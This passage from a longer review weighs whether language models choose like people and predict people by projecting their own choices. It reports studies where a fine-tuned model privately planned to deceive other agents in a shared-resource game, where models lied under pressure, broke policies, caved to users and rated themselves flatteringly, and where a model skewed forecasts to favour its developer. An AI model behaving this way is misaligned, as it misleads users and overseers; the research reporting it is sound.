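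The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves while its prompt contained a standard introduction. It named wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers with that introduction, but in about 13 per cent with an empty prompt, not far above the original 9 per cent. They also found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues observed it under full retraining.

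A student may also pick up a topic from its teacher without the teacher's attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Students of the cat-lovers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42 per cent of answers, and students of the cat-haters did so in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The attitude did pass on for the colour crimson. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of teachers that hated it.

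### Predicting a related model

The argument from origin is stronger for two copies of one base model than for a model and a person. The copies have a common ancestor in nearly the sense that Sober intended. Each usually keeps much of what the base model had, and if developers train them separately, neither affects the other. They also have the same kind of machinery, so the objection that the physical mechanisms differ does not apply. How one copy reaches a choice is therefore good evidence of how the other does, unless later training has changed the relevant part, as Ruth's injury changed her reactions to losses.

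Subliminal learning is only indirect evidence that models with a shared origin decide similarly, since it measures what passes from one model to another. It does show that the same small adjustment can have related effects in two copies of a model, which would be surprising if the copies were organised very differently inside. Models from different families have learned from much of the same human writing, but they lack the common starting point that makes transfer strongest.

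Even an exact copy can be hard to predict. Two copies with identical internal numbers will choose different tasks if one is instructed to act as a helpful assistant and the other as an evil character, because the instructions are part of the input to their shared decision process. A model with access to its copy's instructions could, in principle, give itself the same ones and see what it would choose. Without them, it could misjudge its copy for the same reason that mug owners misjudge potential buyers.

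## Whether language models decide as people do

If a language model predicted Marek by working out what it would do in his place, it would be right only when its choice matched his. The way models are trained gives indirect reasons to expect or doubt such a match. Researchers have also tested for it directly by giving models and people the same decisions.

### Three levels of likeness

Suppose a teacher compares two pupils' arithmetic homework. The pupils may have used different methods even if all their answers are right. But if they made the same odd mistakes, they probably worked the same way, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong. To be surer, the teacher could change one number in each problem and see whether both pupils' answers change in the same way.

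A model can match people in its choices, in its pattern of errors, or in the process that produces both. A match in choices is enough to predict Marek's choices in situations like those researchers have tested. A match in errors or process gives more reason to expect good predictions in new situations.

### Matching choices

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compares the responses of 11 language models in nine published experiments on business decisions with human data from a large replication project. None of the 11 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

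In one experiment, a shop must order stock before it knows the demand, and it throws away whatever it does not sell. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If a unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12, another unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 3/12, so the best order is 225. If a unit costs 9 francs, the best order is 75. People order too few units when the cost is low and too many when it is high. The models did the same. GPT-4 ordered an average of 184 units at the low cost and 171 at the high cost, and the largest Llama model ordered 164 and 150.

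The most successful model, Qwen-72B, reproduced the published finding in seven of the nine experiments, while the much smaller Qwen-7B did so in three. The models did worst on experiments with several players. In one of these, customers could take a long queue as a sign of quality and an empty shop as a warning, and no model reproduced both reactions.

Even when a model reproduced the finding, its orders clustered on a few numbers, while people's covered a wide range. Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average distance the model's answers would have to move to match people's. For the largest Llama model, too little spread accounted for more than 70 per cent of that distance in four of the nine experiments.

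Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested whether models' choices change across situations in the same way people's do. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether participants saw the odds or a list of past results. For each version, they compared the share of a model's ten answers that favoured one gamble with the share of people who chose it.

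Among the leading commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at only .42. This probably understates how alike models and people are in general, because people behave unusually on the gambles used. Human choices correlated at just .14 with the rule of taking the higher average payoff.

### Matching errors

Another of the nine business experiments asked participants to forecast demand from past sales. A forecaster who was 10 units too low last week and therefore raises the next forecast by 4 has a reaction rate of 0.4. The best rate is 0 in a stable market, because every surprise is noise, but it was 0.94 in the experiment's changeable market.

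| | Stable market | Changeable market |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Both models overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the changeable one, as people did. But GPT-4 was much less biased than people in the stable market and much more biased in the changeable one, so someone who used it to predict human forecasters would misjudge the size of their bias in both.

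*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people at two Chinese universities on three standard psychological games, with 120 people playing each. In one of them, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number and must work out which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning. Four models scored higher than people, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same. Those four mostly made the mistake of applying the old rule after it had changed, whereas people and DeepSeek-R1 made more errors of other kinds.

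This difference may not show that the four models think differently. Even a perfect player would usually make one old-rule error after each change, because the change is unannounced. The player would then have to guess between the two remaining rules and would be wrong about half the time. Because a perfect player makes no careless slips, its old-rule errors would outnumber its other errors by about two to one.

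In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, guess the colour of the box that hides a coin, and stake between 5 and 95 per cent of their points. People staked around 25 per cent when six boxes were one colour and four were the other, and they staked more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90 per cent whatever the odds, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked under 30 per cent.

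Li and colleagues treat the maximum stake as optimal because it gives the highest average score. But a player trying to make the score grow as fast as possible over many rounds would stake a share of it equal to the difference between the chances of winning and losing, which is 20 per cent at six to four and 80 per cent at nine to one. People's caution at poor odds is therefore not clearly an error. As with Marek's impatience, calling it one requires a normative assumption.

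In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. They put 16 classic questions to 12 models, usually 100 times each, and classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither. "Human-like" meant the irrational answer most people had given in earlier studies.

One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or equal chances of $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so every time, and Llama 3 70B never did.

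Another question tested for the kind of impatience Marek showed over his $10 and $15. Claude and Gemini gave the human-like answer every time, Llama gave it 93 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 never gave it.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
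| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models have enough data and computing power to find the right answers to belief questions, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. For preferences, they also conjecture that training on human ratings pushes models towards what people like. Another possible explanation is that the models' training data included accounts of the experiments, since the prompts reused the published questions. Ge and colleagues changed their prompts to reduce this risk, as did Li and colleagues.

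### Matching the process

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested the process behind choices more directly. They used a theory of human choice that Shleifer had helped to develop. According to the theory, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase this is, by recalling similar ones. Jam may seem like a treat in a farm shop and a staple in a convenience store. The shopper then values each jar as

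u = α_Q q − α_P p

where q is the jar's quality, p is its price, and the two α's are the weights that the shopper gives them. If the jam seems like a treat, quality gets more weight relative to price.

In about 140,000 trials, 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Before each choice, the model read either a cue or its neutral counterpart, drawn from one of five pairs. In one pair, the cue described a buyer who had just earned a small reward, and the neutral sentence described an ordinary purchase. By varying price and quality, the researchers could estimate how each cue changed the weight the models gave to each.

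Like people, every model chose the premium product more often after cues that suggested a treat than after practical cues, on average more than twice as often. The weights the models gave to price and quality matched the theory much less well. For the ten models whose weights the researchers could estimate, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both the expected fall in sensitivity to price and the expected rise in sensitivity to quality. In 62 per cent, only one of these changes appeared, and in 12 per cent neither did. If each weight were equally likely to move either way, 25 per cent would show both changes by chance.

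The models responded systematically to price and quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price lowered its share by an average of 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised its share by 44 points. The models also seemed to carry out the theory's first step, sorting purchases. When the prompt first listed eight other purchases, changing all eight from practical items to treats raised the premium product's share from 49 to 74 per cent. The models therefore appear to sort purchases somewhat as people do, but not to reweigh price and quality in the same way afterwards.

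Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people have different decision mechanisms. No human participants answered the same questions, so this conclusion depends on the theory being right about people. They also suggest that a model may infer from the cue what the user wants. If so, its answer is partly a prediction about the user, and the experiment does not cleanly measure what the model itself would choose.

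Researchers can also study the process by fitting a formula to the choices and comparing its parameters. In Li and colleagues' third game, the Iowa Gambling Task, players learn by trial and error which of four decks pay best. All five models had higher fitted learning rates than people did, and they also chose more consistently.

Such parameters are weaker evidence than they look, because they can depend heavily on which version of a formula is used. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of a standard formula to the same human choices between gambles with stated odds. One parameter measures attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral and values near 0 mean extreme caution. It was 0.87 in one version, similar to the figure for most language models, and 0.04 in the other, which would make people very different from those models. Both versions fitted about equally well, so we cannot tell from the choices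 alone which description of the chooser is correct. This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

### Training for reasoning, and the wording of the prompt

In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at .86 to 1 with the rule of taking the option with the higher average payoff. The choices of conversational models, which developers train mainly to chat and follow instructions, correlated below .5 with that rule. Correlations within each group were above .8, so a model resembled others of its kind much more than people.

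Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the split. A conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical version fell into different groups. This makes sense for gambles, where a model that calculates will find the higher average payoff. Choosing which jam to buy has no such answer, and reasoning had no consistent effect there. When Sun and colleagues let four Qwen 3 models reason first, the cues influenced choices at least as much as they did without reasoning. Only one pair of cues made all four models shift both weights as people do, and those cues told the models almost outright whether to focus on enjoyment or practicality.

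Reasoning models usually made less humanlike choices than conversational models did. But changing the order of the gambles, or presenting gains as losses, strongly affected conversational models and had much less effect on people and reasoning models.

How a prompt presents the odds also affects how closely models resemble people. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated odds with a list of past results, all the leading models chose more like people, and the conversational models much more so. But people's choices also changed, coming closer to maximising their average payoff. That shift probably explains much of the reasoning models' increased resemblance to people.

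Advice in a prompt can have the opposite of its intended effect. Bini and colleagues told models to answer as rational investors, which raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. For three of the preference questions, they then added a summary of common human mistakes and told the models to avoid them. The share of rational answers fell by 29 points. Describing the mistakes may have prompted the models to make them, despite the instruction not to.

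Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o played their games similarly when they changed the scenario, the scoring, or the age and gender assigned to it. Players in those games see the result of each choice before making the next, and this feedback may matter more than the wording. Whatever explains the differing results, if a model decides as people do on one prompt, that is weak evidence that it will do so on another.

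### Likeness as models improve

The studies cover different generations of models and compare them with people in different ways.

| Study | Models | Human comparison | Likeness tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, June 2025 | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | 120 people per game | Choices, errors, fitted process |
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Qwen 2.5 | Data from a replication project | Choices, errors |
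| Bini and colleagues, January 2026 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Claude 2 and 3, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, Llama 2 and 3 | Majority answers in older studies | Errors |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | Include GPT-4.1 and 5.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Olmo 3 | 360 people, pooled | Choices, fitted process |
| Sun and colleagues, September 2026 | Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.2, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Theory and earlier findings | Choices, process |

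Bini and colleagues found opposite trends for preferences and beliefs. Compared with older models of similar scale, newer ones were 27 percentage points more likely to give a human-like answer to a preference question, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer to a belief question. Within the same generation, larger models were 24 points more likely than smaller ones to give a rational answer to a belief question. They were also 22 points more likely to give a human-like answer to a preference question, but this difference was not statistically significant.

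As models become more capable, they can therefore first become more like people and then surpass them. When Bini and colleagues showed models a random series and asked for the next value, smaller models overestimated how long highs and lows would last, as people do, while larger models were close to correct. The smaller models would have been a better basis for predicting a human forecaster.

The trend in preferences may not have continued either. The models in that study date from 2022 to 2024. Ge and colleagues tested newer reasoning models, which chose less like people on gambles than conversational models did. Larger open models, however, tended to resemble both people and the payoff rule more closely than smaller ones did. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models generally matched human data better. Sun and colleagues' shopping experiment showed no consistent trend with size.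 The cues affected the two largest Qwen 3 models less than the two smaller ones, but affected the largest Gemma 3 model about three times as much as the smallest.

Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table. The direction of change depends on the task and the training, so these results do not show whether the newest models are more like people or less.

### The gap between one person and another

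People also differ widely from one another, so a model's decisions could differ from the average person's and still match Marek's as closely as Helen's do. To test this, a study would have to compare how much a model differs from a person with how much two people differ from each other, and none of the five does so.

A model's answer may be closer to a person's answer than another person's would be. Suppose people's answers to a numerical question have a standard deviation of σ, and a model always gives an answer that is d away from their average. The average squared gap is σ² + d² between the model and a random person, and 2σ² between two random people. By this measure, the model is closer whenever d is smaller than σ. For example, if shopkeepers' orders have a standard deviation of 50 units and the model is 30 units off their average, the average squared gap is 3,400 between the model and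 a random shopkeeper, and 5,000 between two random shopkeepers.

Too little variety is a serious fault in a model that represents a whole population, but not in one that predicts a single person. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews early evidence that AI shopping agents concentrate their purchases on a few products, which would badly misrepresent a market. The same tendency could help predict an individual customer's purchases if those products are popular. However, this advantage comes from being near the average, not from deciding as the customer does, and always predicting the average order would work even better.

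Ge and colleagues' highest correlation, .42, is also hard to judge on its own, because they compared each model with the pooled choices of everyone in the sample, and a single person might not match the pool well either. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose the first gamble in half of the problems and 40 per cent do in the other half. Someone who chooses with those probabilities would have a correlation of only .2 with the pooled shares. The model has an advantage over a single person, because averaging its ten answers removes some of the randomness present in a person's single answer.

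Pooling can also hide how consistent individuals are. If 60 per cent of people always choose the first gamble and the rest always choose the second, the pooled choices look indecisive even though each person always makes the same choice. This may partly explain why Ge and colleagues found models more decisive than the human pool. It may also partly explain a result from the Iowa Gambling Task, where the 120 people together ended up dividing their choices evenly between the two best decks, while each model favoured one. Many of those people may also have favoured one deck.

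Zhang and colleagues do compare people with people, but their benchmark is the distance between groups at different test sites. Two large groups can have almost the same range of answers even when the members of each group differ greatly from one another, so this benchmark is stricter than one based on differences between individuals.

They also found that making a model's choice of words more random could bring its range of answers closer to the human one. For Qwen-32B, adjusting the settings that control this randomness reduced the mismatch by 12 to 76 per cent, depending on the experiment. But people also differ from each other in consistent ways. If Marek is more cautious than Helen today, he will probably be more cautious next week. A model with randomly varied answers could match the range of choices in their office without matching either of them from one decision to the next.

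## How language models predict people

A language model that decides differently from people might still predict them well, because it doesn't have to use its own decisions as a guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, makes this point about AI in general in *Sympathetic Minds*, on the website Read the Sequences. He thinks people rely on empathy because a brain is too complicated to work out from scratch in a lifetime, but each person already has a similar brain to experiment on. An AI system could instead model another mind directly, as it would model anything else, without putting itself into a similar state.

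Language models could use either method, because training on human writing gives them both information about people and their own ways of choosing.

### A test that would separate the two

If a model's predictions about people match its own choices, it may be projecting, or it may have learned both from the same text. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models' biases depend heavily on the human behaviour documented in their training data. It suggests that even scientific studies describing a bias as a mistake can make models more likely to show it. A model trained on text about people's dislike of losses might therefore avoid losses and predict that people will too, without either tendency causing the other.

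A better test would change what the model itself would choose, keep its information about people fixed, and see whether its predictions move. Suppose the model predicts what share of people will take a gamble by averaging two figures:

P = ws + (1 − w)t

Here s is how often the model would take the gamble itself, t is the share of people who would take it according to what the model has learned, and w is the weight on the model's own choice. If researchers raise s from 0.3 to 0.7 and the prediction P rises from 0.50 to 0.60, then w is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 for a model that relied only on theory and 1 for a model that only projected.

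Researchers already have ways to change s. Gilg and colleagues changed which tasks a model chose by adjusting its internal activity, and *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to attitudes towards risk. But an adjustment that makes a model favour risky options might also make it answer "the risky one" to any question. To rule this out, researchers could check that the model's predictions stay the same for targets it has no reason to treat as similar to itself.

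A model's preferences could also affect its predictions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when users were considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when they were considering OpenAI. This looks more like wishful thinking than projection, since the question was not about someone in Claude's position. When users asked for a random pick between two leisure activities, several models more often picked the one they preferred themselves, but they were choosing for the user rather than predicting what the user would choose.

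Nobody appears to have run the separating test in full. The available studies compare models' predictions with their choices, or change something other than the models' own dispositions.

### Predicting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used a large collection of human choices between pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. At least 15 people had chosen between the gambles in each pair. The researchers gave 9,831 of the pairs to models from 2024. Separate prompts asked the models to predict one person's choice, to predict how many people would choose each gamble, and to choose for themselves. Some prompts asked for an immediate answer, and others asked for step-by-step reasoning first.

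The table shows the results with reasoning. The "payoff rule" is to take the gamble with the higher average payoff, or expected value.

| Model | Predictions of a person's choice and the payoff rule | Predictions of a person's choice and people's actual choices | Model's own choices and the payoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | .57 | .46 | .52 |
| Llama 3 70B | .80 | .62 | .84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .76 | .58 | Not tested |
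| GPT-4 Turbo | .93 | .64 | .91 |
| GPT-4o | .94 | .61 | .93 |

People's choices correlated at only .48 with the payoff rule. Every model predicted that people would follow the rule more closely than they did, and GPT-4o overestimated how closely by the most.

When models answered immediately, they followed the rule less closely but didn't predict people any better. GPT-4o's quick predictions correlated at .28 with the rule and .48 with people's choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's quick predictions. The best fit suggested that GPT-4 Turbo usually predicted choices as if people weighed payoffs by their probabilities, but sometimes as if they ignored the probabilities.

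Asking GPT-4o for the share of people who would choose each gamble also lowered the correlation between its answers and the payoff rule, to .85, but their correlation with people's choices stayed about the same, at .58. The average squared error fell from 0.16 to 0.13, probably because its answers could now reflect disagreement among people.

These results fit self-projection. Models whose own choices followed the payoff rule more closely also predicted that people would follow it more closely. GPT-4o would make much the same predictions if it worked out what it would choose and assumed a person would choose the same.

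However, the results have other possible explanations. A model that reasons step by step about a gamble may calculate the average payoff whatever the question is. The prompt also described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and this information about the target points towards the payoff rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may overestimate how well people reason because they learn from books and articles, which are edited to remove mistakes.

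A side test makes simple projection less likely. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of men and women of various ages, and then of a monkey. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions for the people correlated at about .97 with the payoff rule and .54 with people's actual choices. Its predictions for the monkey correlated less with the rule, at .87, and more with people's actual choices, at .63.

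If GPT-4o had attributed its own choices to every target, its predictions for monkeys and people would have been the same. It may have projected its choices onto people but not onto monkeys, just as Helen wouldn't project hers onto a toddler. Or it may have relied on a theory that people gamble rationally and monkeys do so less often. The test doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that GPT-4o could produce more humanlike predictions than the ones it gave for humans.

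### Inferring what someone wants

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They used a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, such as a black candy. Taking a black candy over a bag of two other candies suggests a stronger liking than taking it over one other candy.

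Psychologists often model such inferences by assuming that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^U, where U is the total value of the items in it. Suppose every other candy is worth 1 to the chooser, and the black one is worth either 1 or 3. The chance of choosing the black candy over two others is 0.27 if it is worth 1 and 0.73 if it is worth 3, so the choice is 2.7 times as likely at the higher value. Against one other candy, the chances are 0.50 and 0.88, a ratio of only about 1.8.

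After reasoning, GPT-4o ranked the 47 candy choices much as people did, with a correlation of .97. The correlation was .87 when the items were electric shocks. People's rankings of the candy choices correlated at .98 with a rational model's predictions, so people also interpret others as choosing rationally. Liu and colleagues think this could explain why people find models' imitations of human behaviour convincing.

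The experiment compared GPT-4o's inferences with people's inferences, not with any chooser's real preferences, so their agreement does not show that GPT-4o can tell what someone wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, people and GPT-4o both made the normative assumption that the chooser's planner usually picks whatever has the highest reward. If Marek grabbed a bag of candies without looking, both would misread him in the same way. GPT-4o may have learned this assumption from the way people write about one another.

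People also expect others to gamble more rationally than they do themselves. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people who avoid or seek risk expect others to do the same, but less strongly. People seem to predict others by starting from their own preferences and moving towards the payoff rule, which suggests a w between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices in their 9,831 pairs, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o predicts them any worse than a person would. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compares models with people on predicting health behaviour, and finds that the models were about as accurate as human raters who read the same descriptions of people. The study suggests that the remaining errors come from the gap between imagining behaviour and doing it, which affects both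 the models and the raters.

### Newer models and a guessing game

No later work directly repeats the gamble predictions with the models of 2026. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models follow the payoff rule more consistently in their own choices. Most older models could calculate the average payoff but gave more weight to the scenario's details. If newer models projected their more rational choices onto people, their predictions about gamblers should have become less accurate. Models that relied on what they had read about people would not have this problem.

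A study of lottery choices suggests that models don't always predict that people will choose the option with the higher average payoff. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each participant's age, gender, education and income, and asked them to predict the participant's choices. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people made, although o1-mini, a reasoning model, came closer. A model that chose the higher average payoff itself and projected that habit onto others would not overestimate their caution.

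More direct evidence against simple projection comes from a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they have all worked this out, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to 0. A player who assumes that everyone will choose the same number as she does needs a number that equals two-thirds of itself, and the only such number is 0.

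Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the game 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". In 21 of the models, the typical median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. A guess of 20 fits an expected average of 30. These models therefore predicted that people would play quite differently from systems like themselves.

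The other seven models, mostly older or smaller, did not distinguish consistently between opponents. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, typically guessed 50 against all of them. Kim interprets distinguishing between opponents as a sign of self-awareness, but a general belief that AI systems calculate carefully and people don't would be enough to produce it.

Kim collected no human guesses, but people in earlier experiments most often guessed between about 22 and 33, so an expected average of 30 is reasonable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that more capable models tend to reason towards the theoretical solution, which takes them further from how people play. So models can predict roughly how people play this game without playing that way themselves. But researchers have studied the game for three decades, and their results are probably in the models' training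 data. When predicting decisions that people have written less about, a model might rely more on what it would choose itself.

### When researchers assign the choice

Some earlier research looked for the false consensus effect in models. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral the four stories that Ross and colleagues used with students in 1977. Each model answered as 40 invented students who differed in name, gender and nationality.

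When the models chose freely, their students rarely disagreed with one another. All 40 of GPT-4's students, for example, preferred to write a term paper alone. The experiment needed students on both sides, so Choi and colleagues told the models that they had chosen one option or the other and asked what percentage of the public would agree.

Each model gave significantly higher estimates for its assigned choice in three of the four stories. In the term-paper story, Claude estimated that 60 per cent of people would write alone when it was assigned that choice, and 40 per cent when it was assigned group work. GPT-4's two estimates for this story were almost identical, at 60.0 and 59.7 per cent.

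Assigning a model a choice changes the prompt but not the model's own dispositions. GPT-4 preferred to write alone even when the prompt described it as having chosen the group. It could have treated the assigned choice as one student's answer, like the single chip in Dawes's example, or as a hint about the estimate the user wanted.

The study also shows how easily the prompt could change the estimates. In the supermarket story, Claude's estimates were about 25 percentage points higher for whichever option Choi and colleagues had assigned to it. When they added an argument against that option, Claude's estimates for that option were about 30 points lower instead. Claude's own preference had not changed, so the argument must have caused the difference.

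Choi and colleagues report in a footnote that the effect also appeared in cases where the models chose freely and their choices were divided, which is closer to the human experiment. But the researchers had set the models to avoid random variation, so the choices differed mainly because the descriptions of the students differed. Those descriptions could also have affected the estimates directly.

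### Changing what a model has read about people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed a model's information about people instead of its choices. They started with 1,625 realistic scenarios of people using AI assistants, such as a researcher surveying a field. A language model then used these scenarios to write four versions of a collection of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents. The versions described the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just finishing the task. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each version.

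The copy that had read about exploitation attributed bad intent to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the original model and the other copies. For requests that could serve good or bad purposes, the figures were 99 per cent and at most 23 per cent.

Evidence about a particular user did not correct this suspicion. The other models were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to suspect an ambiguous request if the user's earlier requests had been exploitative rather than helpful, but the suspicious copy was equally suspicious in both cases. Helen would be making a similar mistake if she still expected Marek to be humiliated after hearing him laugh with relief.

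When documents about exploitation made up 1 per cent of the training text, the model endorsed their account of users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text alone. A fairly small amount of training text about people can therefore strongly affect a model's predictions about them, and make those predictions badly wrong if the text is misleading.

The experiment does not rule out self-projection, because reading about exploitative users also changed how the model behaved. Kumar and colleagues ran a simulation in which five agents share a lake and must leave enough fish to breed. Groups of five original models kept the fish stock going for the full 12 months. When the suspicious copy replaced one of them, the stock did not last 12 months in any of the 15 runs, and the copy privately planned to mislead the others every time. Perhaps it expected people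 to exploit others because it had become willing to do so itself.

A further comparison weakens that explanation and comes closest to the separating test. Kumar and colleagues trained another copy on text about AI systems behaving badly. Its conduct worsened, and groups made up entirely of this copy also exhausted the lake in all 15 runs, but it endorsed only 7.8 per cent of the hostile claims about users.

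However, the two copies behaved badly in somewhat different ways. Five of the 15 groups that contained a single copy trained on bad AI behaviour lasted the full 12 months, and that copy rarely planned to deceive anyone. The hostile claims were also about the motives of people who use AI assistants, not what a person would do at the lake. A model that projected its own behaviour onto people might expect them to overfish without also believing that they use AI assistants to exploit others.

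Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a trust game, in which a model receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner may return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, the suspicious copy sent an average of 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Its distrust was therefore specific to people rather than a general reluctance to send money.

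The amount a model sends doesn't always reflect how much it predicts it will get back. With AI users with a record of generous returns, the suspicious copy and the copy that had read about helpful users both predicted they would get about $15 back if they sent the full $10. But the suspicious copy sent $3.70, while the other sent about $8.60.

### Whether a model knows what it would do

A model could try to predict Marek by asking itself what it would do in his place, but it would need to answer accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can accurately say what they would do. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, which tested behaviours such as lying under pressure, breaking company policies and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared several ways of predicting how each model's behaviour would vary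 between situations.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its record in other situations | .19 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | .28 |
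| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the exact questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

The model's predictions improved when it saw the exact questions, but they were no better when it was asked about itself than when it was asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, presumably learned from text about assistants, but little knowledge of their own tendencies. The largest recent models in the study did not predict their own behavior detectably better than smaller ones did.

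Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Given only a description of the situation, they estimated that they would behave harmfully 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. If a model based its prediction of Marek on this view of itself, it would predict that Marek behaves better than the model does.

These findings do not rule out every kind of self-projection. Helen can imagine this disappointment and see how she reacts, without knowing how often she resigns after one. A model could similarly work through Marek's situation, make a choice, and attribute that choice to him. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate rates of behaviour instead of making decisions, so their results are evidence mainly against projecting from a description of oneself.

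Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to predict itself in a way that other models cannot. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Felix Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that a model has no further advantage in predicting itself. If Song and colleagues are right, similarity improves predictions between models, as the defence from shared origin implies.

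Training a model on records of its own behaviour creates another problem, because the training also changes the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that models trained this way got better at some narrow predictions about themselves, but were still partly describing how they had behaved before it.

### Training on human choices

Developers can also make a model's choices more like people's by training it on people's choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, a language model trained on individual decisions from a wide range of psychological experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) describes Centaur as often predicting human behaviour better than models that psychologists designed for a single task.

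Centaur blurs the distinction between projection and theory-based prediction. Given a description of an experiment, it outputs the choice a participant would likely make, so this output is both its own choice and its prediction. Training on records of people's choices has made its decision process, f, more like people's, g. Researchers can check the match on people whose choices were not in the training data, so they don't need a shared origin as evidence that Centaur is reliable.

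Asano and colleagues criticise Centaur's training data for not tracking the same people across experiments. Centaur could learn what people tend to do, but it was never trained to use someone's behaviour in one task to predict that person's behaviour in another. To fill this gap, the researchers had 601 people complete several of 12 tasks, which involved learning which options give the highest rewards, weighing risks and delays, recognising patterns, and sharing money. The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, uses a participant's choices in one task to predict their choices in another.

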